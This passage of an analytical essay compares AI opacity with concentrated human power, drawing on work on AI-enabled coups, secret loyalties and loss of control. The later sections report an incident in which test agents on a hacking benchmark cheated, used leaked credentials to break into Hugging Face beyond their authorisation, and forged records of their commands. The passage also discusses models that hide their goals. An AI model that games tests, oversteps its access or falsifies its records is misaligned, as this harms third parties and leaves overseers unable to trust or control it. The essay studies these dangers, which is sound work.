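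Hill may also exaggerate how similar people are. Morris and colleagues found that only about 40% of their participants weighed all the attributes, as classical theories of rational choice assume. The rest used shortcuts, such as considering only the most important attribute. This is only modest evidence against Hill, because his argument depends more on what people want than on how they choose a home. But people also differ in what they want, and some care very little about the suffering of others.

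AI systems can be more uniform than people. If a thousand banks used exact copies of one model, a flaw that researchers found in one copy would be present in all of them, whereas each loan officer would need a separate investigation. The drawback is that all the banks would make the same mistake, while a good applicant whom one loan officer dislikes can try another. The developer might also replace the model within months, and some of the researchers' findings would no longer apply.

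The best answer to this argument is that people can test and inspect AI in ways that are impossible with a person. Suppose a bank suspects that place of birth affects its lending decisions. It could give its model 10,000 invented applications, submit them again with only the place of birth changed, and count how many decisions changed. A loan officer would get tired, remember the earlier applications and probably guess the purpose of the test. Researchers can also alter a model's internal activity to see what happens, which they could not safely or ethically do to the officer's brain. These methods partly substitute for the long experience people have of one another.

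These tests have limits that matter for Hill's more serious examples. The bank's test would check for a problem somebody had thought of, but might miss the proxy formed by phone settings and shopping hours. A capable model might detect that it is being tested and behave differently, as a loan officer might when her manager is watching. Defenders can therefore make a good case for a lending model with a narrow task, but a weaker one for a general-purpose system that acts in situations nobody has tested.

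Günther and Kasirzadeh use the same advantage to argue for a higher standard for algorithms. They think any decision-maker should be as transparent as it can be with reasonable effort, and software is often easier to make transparent than a brain. On this view, a bank that could test its model for bias in an afternoon but doesn't has less excuse than a bank that cannot find out why its loan officer distrusts certain applicants.

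## Which kind of opacity the comparison with concentrated human power turns on

A loan officer whose real reasons nobody can check may treat applicants unfairly, but a ruler in the same position may start a war. A sceptic of AI warnings can therefore argue that we should worry about the old danger of too much power in too few human hands, and that opaque machines add little to it. Whether this is right depends on which of Burrell's three kinds of opacity causes the harm when power is concentrated.

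### What has limited powerful people

Concentrated human power is the ability of one person or a small group to do large-scale harm without effective checks. It is dangerous even if those who hold it are not unusually wicked. Anyone can be cruel, deluded or wrong, but most people have colleagues or neighbours who can stop them, and a dictator may not.

Few rulers have escaped every check, though. Rival states defeated Napoleon. In July 1974 the US Supreme Court ordered President Nixon to hand over secret recordings of his conversations, and he resigned about two weeks later. Stalin died in March 1953, and within months his successors had released more than a million prisoners. In August 1991 hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow and gave up after three days, partly because elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament.

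The need for other people's cooperation may be the most general of these limits. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar point out in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that even dictators need soldiers to fight, civil servants to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy going. This dependence spreads some power throughout society.

Opacity weakens most of these limits. A court needs evidence, a rival needs warning, and a soldier can refuse to take part in a coup only if he realises he is in one. Nixon's recordings mattered because they showed what he had been withholding. Death is the exception, since it removes a ruler whether or not anyone knows his plans.

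### Official secrets and rule by algorithm

In *Economy and Society*, published after he died in 1920, Max Weber described how officials gain power from both deliberate withholding and other people's lack of expertise. He called the official secret an invention of bureaucracy and thought officials defended secrecy far beyond fields such as diplomacy, where it had some justification. He wrote that a bureaucracy naturally prefers a parliament that is poorly informed and therefore powerless.

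Weber also saw that officials' expertise could weaken a ruler, who is an amateur by comparison. Frederick the Great issued decrees against serfdom in Prussia, but according to Weber they came to little because his officials ignored them as an amateur's passing ideas. The king kept his legal authority but could not follow his officials' work closely enough to make them obey. Ignorance therefore limited his power as well as his subjects' freedom.

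John Danaher drew a similar distinction for computers in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016). By "algocracy" he meant government in which algorithms structure and constrain what people can do. One worry he described is that such systems are hidden, because they collect and use data without people's knowledge or consent. The other is that they are incomprehensible, because people cannot follow the reasoning behind a decision even when they know about it. He considered incomprehensibility the harder problem for democratic government, which needs citizens who can understand and contest public decisions.

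Danaher's hidden rule corresponds to deliberate withholding. His incomprehensible rule covers both lack of expertise and inherent complexity, and the difference between them is important here. If the government's engineers can follow a system that citizens cannot, they have an advantage over those citizens, much as Weber's officials did. If the engineers cannot follow it either, nobody has that advantage, and the government may be in Frederick's position.

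### The sceptic's argument

The argument that AI adds little to the danger of human power has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Only something with great power can do harm on a large scale.
2. Machines have only the power that people give them.
3. The people who give a machine power can disclose how it works, restrict what it does or switch it off.
4. Therefore, the danger of a powerful machine is the danger of the people behind it, and opacity is a tool they use to escape checks.

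If this is correct, deliberate withholding is the only form of opacity that matters much to the comparison. Inherent complexity would matter mainly as an excuse, as when a bank says its model is too complicated to be worth disclosing.

Burrell's later work gives the sceptic some support. In *Automated Decision-Making as Domination* (First Monday, 2024), she criticised computer scientists for treating injustice as an unfair distribution of results, which they can measure and correct in code. Drawing on the philosopher Iris Marion Young, she argued that injustice is better described as domination, in which institutions prevent people from taking part in decisions about their own lives. Even if a bank published a readable formula that made equally few mistakes for every group, its applicants would still have no say in the rules. Burrell therefore wanted remedies beyond code, including legislation,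 organised resistance and bans on some uses.

Philosophers in the republican tradition also treat domination as a problem of power. On their view, a slave with a kind master is unfree even if the master never interferes, because he could interfere whenever he liked. In *Making Sense of Digital Domination*, Maas defines domination as superior and arbitrary power and argues that even some seemingly innocent AI systems dominate citizens. In *Algorithmic domination in the gig economy*, Muldoon and Raekstad (2022) examine ride-hailing and food delivery and argue that algorithms can sustain a system in which a company's owners and managers dominate its workers. This is close to the sceptic's picture, since people do the dominating and use the algorithm to do it.

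Opacity still matters. *Digital Domination* (2025) argues that people are free only if they can hold algorithms and their developers accountable. A courier whose app stops offering her work needs to know why before she can contest the decision. If her managers know and won't tell her, a court can order them to. If they don't know either, she can still hold them responsible for using the app, but neither she nor the court can find out whether the decision was a mistake.

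The sceptic's argument also depends heavily on what "give" means. Suppose a company gives an AI agent an account containing €1,000, and the agent finds a password that opens somebody else's account. On a narrow reading, the company gave it only the €1,000, so a machine can have power that nobody gave it and the second premise is false. On a broad reading, the company gave it both accounts, because the agent's access to the second followed from the company's original decision. But then the third premise is doubtful, because a company cannot disclose or restrict a power it does not know its agent has.

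### Owners who cannot interpret their own system

Vold and Harris set out the opposing view, that people might lose control of an AI system, as an argument in several steps. Slightly condensed, it runs:

1. People could build an AI system with a decisive strategic advantage over human intelligence.
2. People might be unable to control such a system.
3. How capable a system is does not determine what goals it has, so this one's goals might conflict with human values.
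4. AI systems are likely to adopt certain subgoals, such as acquiring resources, that would harm human interests.
5. Therefore, people could build an AI system that threatens humanity's survival.

They use "decisive strategic advantage" to mean ability well above the human level in some important domains, not necessarily enough to dominate the world. They note that a narrower system could also be dangerous if it ran something critical enough, such as stock markets or military decisions. They think the final outcome is possible but very improbable, and would come about indirectly, for example if a system used up resources that people need to live.

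Vold and Harris use opacity to support the step about losing control. Their example is AlphaGo, the program that beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in 2016. Some of its winning moves surprised its engineers and expert players, who then struggled to interpret them. Vold and Harris argue that if even experts cannot predict or interpret a system, it could go badly wrong before anyone realises they should intervene.

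AlphaGo is a weak example of lost control, because its engineers could have switched it off at any time. They also knew its goal, so they could predict that it would tend to win even though they could not predict its moves. Inherent complexity is more dangerous when it hides a system's goals, because nobody can then tell what the system's unexpected moves are for. Opacity therefore also affects the step about goals. If engineers could reliably read a system's goals from its weights, they could reject a system with bad goals before it had any power, and it would matter less that capable systems can have almost any goal.

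People might not be able to stop a much more capable system even if they understood it perfectly, just as a beginner can understand each of a chess master's threats and still lose. Understanding the system would help most before it was deployed, when people could still decide not to use it.

### Whether deployment is still a human choice

A sceptic can reply that somebody must have decided to use the system. If a zoo releases a tiger, we would not say that the tiger took power from the zoo. Likewise, an owner who puts an AI they cannot interpret in charge of a power grid has made a reckless choice, and any disaster that follows is a human failing. Kroll's view that inscrutability is a designer's choice lends this reply some support.

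The reply is right about blame, but the sceptic's conclusion was about the source of the danger. A person can be to blame for a danger without intending it or being able to end it, just as a zookeeper who opens a tiger's cage may not be able to get the tiger back inside.

Disclosure helps against an owner with a harmful plan because it can expose the plan. When the owner means well and has already published everything, people still cannot tell from the published material what the system will do. They need a way to find out the system's aims, or else they must keep it away from anything important. A sceptic could accept this and choose to keep it away. That is often the right choice, but an owner can only weigh the risk sensibly with some idea of what the system might do, and inherent complexity makes that harder to know.

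The choice may also be less free than it sounds. Vold and Harris describe an AI race in which each competitor has an incentive to neglect safety to get ahead. Two governments might each prefer that neither put an uninterpretable AI in charge of its weapons, yet both might choose to do so because each expects the other to.

### Three ways that AI could help someone seize power

A ruler who needs fewer people has less to fear if they refuse to cooperate. In April 2025, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar examined how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to take control of a state, including an established democracy. They assumed AI systems far more capable than any that existed then, able to outperform the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking. They identified three risk factors, each of which involves opacity in a different way.

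One is exclusive access to such abilities. The heads of an AI company or a government might restrict the strongest systems to themselves, perhaps citing security. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening, so a group with exclusive access would not have to match a whole army. Exclusive access depends mainly on deliberate withholding. Outsiders may not know what the insiders' systems can do, just as readers of METR's redacted report on Anthropic could not see most of the evidence for its conclusions. But the removal test shows a limit to disclosure. If a company announced that its unreleased AI could defeat any cyber defence, outsiders would know about the danger but still have no comparable system. Forethought's report therefore recommends sharing the capabilities themselves among several independent parties,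 as well as information about them.

Another is a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition deliberately built into a model to serve one person's or group's interests. Like a spy, such a system would appear to work for the public or its employer. Unlike a spy, it could be copied into a whole workforce, and its loyalty might pass to later systems it helped build. Researchers have shown in demonstrations that AI can hide its true goals until it has a chance to act on them.

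Secret loyalties combine two causes of opacity. The first is deliberate withholding, because whoever arranged the loyalty knows about it and conceals it. The second is inherent complexity. Nobody can yet reliably read a model's aims from its weights, so a government that obtained the weights might still not find the loyalty. Without that complexity, anyone who had the weights could easily find it. Auditors sometimes succeed despite the complexity, and three teams found a hidden objective when they had a model's weights and training data.

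Inherent complexity is also a problem for the conspirators. They know which loyalty they intended the model to have, but they cannot inspect its aims any better than an auditor can. The model might serve them only as long as doing so furthers some other aim. Forethought considers a case in which coup leaders unwittingly use AI that only pretends to share their goals. Such a coup might succeed for a while, until the AI systems seized power themselves.

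The remaining risk factor is open loyalty to one leader. In one of the report's scenarios, a popular president announces that AI systems throughout the executive branch will give priority to presidential orders, with minimal checks on whether those orders are legal. Officials resign in protest and the press objects, but the president goes ahead. No form of opacity is involved. Everyone knows whom the systems obey, and they are dangerous because the president no longer needs the officials who resigned.

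| Risk factor | Form of opacity | What would reduce the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive access | Deliberate withholding | Disclosure, and sharing the capabilities with others |
| Secret loyalty | Deliberate withholding, hidden by inherent complexity | Full access for auditors, and better ways to find a model's aims |
| Open loyalty to one leader | None | Legal and technical limits on whose orders the systems follow |

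Lack of expertise is not in the table because it causes none of the three, but it makes all of them harder to prevent. Legislators who do not understand what an AI system can do may approve it without asking whose orders it will follow. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore want governments to build technical skill in the legislature as well as the executive.

The report analyses what could happen and has no record of actual AI-enabled coups to draw on, so it cannot show how likely any of these risks is. It still gives the sceptic a good deal of support, because the danger comes from a person in every scenario except the one in which the AI seizes power for itself, and the clearest scenario does not require opacity.

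### Four cases with equal power

Real rulers and real AI systems differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell how much opacity contributes to the danger. Imagine four cases in which whoever or whatever is in charge has the same power to command an army and cut off cities' electricity. In the first, a secretive ruler has no AI. In the second, a ruler has an AI that her engineers understand thoroughly, but she keeps it secret from the public. In the third, a ruler has a secret AI that neither he nor his engineers can understand. In the fourth, a well-meaning elected government runs an AI and has published everything about it, but nobody understands how it works or what it is aiming at. Removing one form of opacity at a time gives the following results.

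| Case | Remove withholding | Remove lack of expertise | Remove inherent complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretive ruler without AI | Soldiers, courts and rivals learn the plan and may resist | Little changes while the plan is secret | There is no machine to explain |
| Ruler with a secret, well-understood AI | Outsiders learn what the AI will do on her orders | Little changes while the AI is secret | Already absent |
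| Ruler with a secret AI he cannot understand | Outsiders learn that it exists, but not what it is aiming at | Little changes, because experts cannot understand it either | The ruler learns whether it will obey him |
| Published AI that nobody understands | Already absent | Little changes, for the same reason | The public and the government can examine its aims |

The sceptic is right about the ruler who has no AI and the ruler whose AI is well understood. Both know what they intend, and other people would know too if the rulers stopped hiding it. A ruler's mind is as hard to read as anyone's, but Hill's contrast between familiar human minds and unfamiliar AI gives some reason to think that a ruler's aims are of a kind people have met before.

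Disclosure would still do less against the ruler with the well-understood AI than against the ruler without AI. The ruler without AI relies on soldiers, any of whom may refuse an order once they learn what it is for. If machines have replaced the soldiers, the people who learn of a leaked plan no longer have any orders to refuse. The public might know exactly what was about to happen and be unable to prevent it. AI can therefore weaken disclosure as a remedy even when it is easy to understand.

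When a ruler cannot understand his AI, it may pursue aims of its own or he may misuse it, and a remedy for the first danger may worsen the second. If researchers found a way to read the AI's aims and only the ruler had it, he could confirm that the AI was obedient and use it with more confidence, whereas a cautious tyrant might have held back while he was unsure. Frederick wanted to end serfdom, but if he had wanted something worse, better control of his officials might not have helped his subjects. Independent auditors could use the same method to reveal that the AI served the ruler and not the law. Reducing inherent complexity therefore protects people against an AI with aims of its own, but it protects them against the AI's owner only if he does not keep the results to himself.

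The sceptic's argument does not cover the published AI. Nobody is withholding anything, so there is nothing for a court to order released or a whistleblower to leak. The sceptic can rightly say that the government should never have given the AI so much power. But the AI and the secretive ruler have equal power by assumption, and the AI is worrying because no one can tell what it will do with that power. Only an explanation of its aims, or other strong evidence about them, would help.

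Publication might create a separate problem, because if anyone can copy the AI, a would-be tyrant can too. He may find it useful even if nobody understands it, since people use plenty of things they don't understand. Removing all secrecy could therefore increase the number of people with dangerous power, which is one reason developers give for keeping some weights and methods private.

The four cases show which remedy each danger needs, but not which danger is greater, because that depends on how often each case would arise and the equal power in all four is only an assumption. The sceptic is right to emphasise withholding if AI systems gain much power only as the obedient tools of particular people, but inherent complexity becomes much more important if they can gain it in other ways.

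### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 gives some evidence about this, on a much smaller scale. AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, although nobody had told them to. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated and reported their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one model, which OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes as an internal prototype not intended for release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

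The agents were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. Each had to break into a target program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets cannot be broken into this way, and agents with impossible tasks began to look for ways to cheat. OpenAI had intended most of its agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found that they could leave one another messages in a shared store of software.

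Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without breaking into the targets. Submitting one would have been enough for a perfect score, but they had read a paper about the test and concluded that an automated scorer would check their records to see how they had got the flag. OpenAI was not running any such check. The agents spent the next few days trying to deceive the scorer they imagined, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly hoping to learn how the scorer worked.

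This is hard to reconcile with the claim that machines have only the power people give them, at least on the narrow reading. OpenAI gave the agents a way to install software, but not access to Hugging Face. They gained that access after one of them found working login credentials exposed on the internet and shared them with the rest.

People at OpenAI could restrict the agents, and they did. Earlier agents had also set up a message board, and on 4 July their traffic caused an outage. OpenAI paused some of its tests and, on 6 July, moved to a fresh copy of the software store, which erased the messages. It approved a restart the next day. By the evening of 8 July, the agents had set up the board from which they would attack Hugging Face. According to a company statement quoted in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem*, an internal team had already seen message-board activity and forbidden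 internet access in late May.

OpenAI had warnings and chose to continue, but METR found no sign of a human plan behind the attack, so publishing OpenAI's intentions would not have revealed one. The people who could have stopped the agents apparently did not foresee what they needed to stop. The agents' power was also limited. Most of them stopped running early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face shut out the others the next day. The incident shows that agents can take access nobody meant them to have, but it does not show that people would be unable to take it back from a more powerful system.

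### What the investigators could learn about motive

METR's team had two main sets of records: more than 70,000 messages and files from the board, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' work, including their raw written reasoning. To study motive, the investigators had AI systems label the reasons that 100 agents gave when they joined the attack during its busiest hour for new recruits, allowing more than one reason per agent.

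| Reason found in the agent's transcript | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to its task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When an AI system picked one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% of them and task solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. The investigators did not have time to check these labels closely. OpenAI reported that its models had judged some tasks impossible and that this appeared to have led them to cheat, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The two accounts are compatible, since impossible tasks would explain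 why the agents wanted to cheat, and the scorer they imagined would explain why they went to such trouble.

The 66 agents interested in infrastructure and credentials fit the prediction that systems with various goals will seek resources. They are only weak evidence for it, because all the agents were taking the same test, nearly all were copies of one model, and they were reading one another's messages.

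Written reasoning can omit what influenced a model, as the experiments with planted hints showed. The agents, however, showed little interest in disguising their reasoning, although they tried to falsify the records of their actions. Many acknowledged that Hugging Face was outside their task, and one noted that "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a short summary with the same title as the full report, adds that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Transcripts would be a poorer guide to a secret loyalty, because a system built to conceal its aims might not write them down.

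The records also had faults. In at least 96 transcripts, agents made it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. The examples METR found were small, obvious tests of the technique, but a more skilful forgery might have escaped notice. OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95% of the messages agents sent through the software store, and some agents also communicated elsewhere.

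The volume of transcripts was a greater obstacle. Many ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Even at one million tokens each, or roughly 750,000 words, 1,300 transcripts would take one person more than 30 years to read full-time. The investigators had six days at OpenAI. They relied mainly on GPT-5.6 Sol, the public model that had taken part in the attack, to read the transcripts, and used about $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI supplied. The model made errors that they did not catch for some time, and it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents whose transcripts it read. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. METR could not rule out that the model had sometimes misled the investigators on purpose.

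Most of this opacity came from the quantity of text, and a larger team with more time could have reduced it. It was harder to determine why this model kept looking for a way to cheat when it could have reported that its task was impossible, and whether it would have done something worse if that had seemed useful. The investigators could not run experiments on the main model to find out, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said that its own researchers could not use it either.

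### Who had to grant access

OpenAI decided which dates were in scope, and METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. The questions did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it belonged to a broader pattern or whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances. They also did not cover a later attack in which agents compromised OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. It allowed only 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, and it cut some of the explanation of how the main model had been trained and used.

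OpenAI was also more open than it had to be. It gave the investigators more than a thousand transcripts that it said were unredacted, let them question nine of its researchers, and invited them back twice when their first set of records was too small. METR took no payment apart from the computing credits, and stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions beyond what the report disclosed. METR also acknowledged a conflict of interest, because the investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. This affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stood by their findings.

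Commenters on the forum LessWrong, where the report appeared as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, were less satisfied. One argued against calling the report independent because OpenAI could redact it and refuse to invite the investigators again. The same commenter wanted OpenAI to allow the kind of access that American transport accident investigators have, or the law to require it after serious incidents. The criticism of the terms is fair, but it gives little reason to doubt the main findings, several of which were embarrassing to OpenAI.

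METR had called for inquiries of this kind before it began work at OpenAI. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wanted companies to log such incidents and investigate what motives were involved in the worst ones and what training conditions produced them. Ideally, independent researchers would do this work or at least review it.

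The removal test sorts the remaining unknowns about the incident by their source. OpenAI could disclose how it trained the main model and what happened after 13 July, so outsiders' ignorance of those facts comes from deliberate withholding. It could also restore the model and let investigators experiment on it. Investigators could give new agents only tasks that were possible, or tell them truthfully that nobody would check how they got the flag, and count how many still tried to break into other people's computers. These experiments would show which conditions set off the behaviour. They might not explain how training had produced a model that responded to those conditions by attacking a third party, and OpenAI's own engineers may be unable to explain it either.
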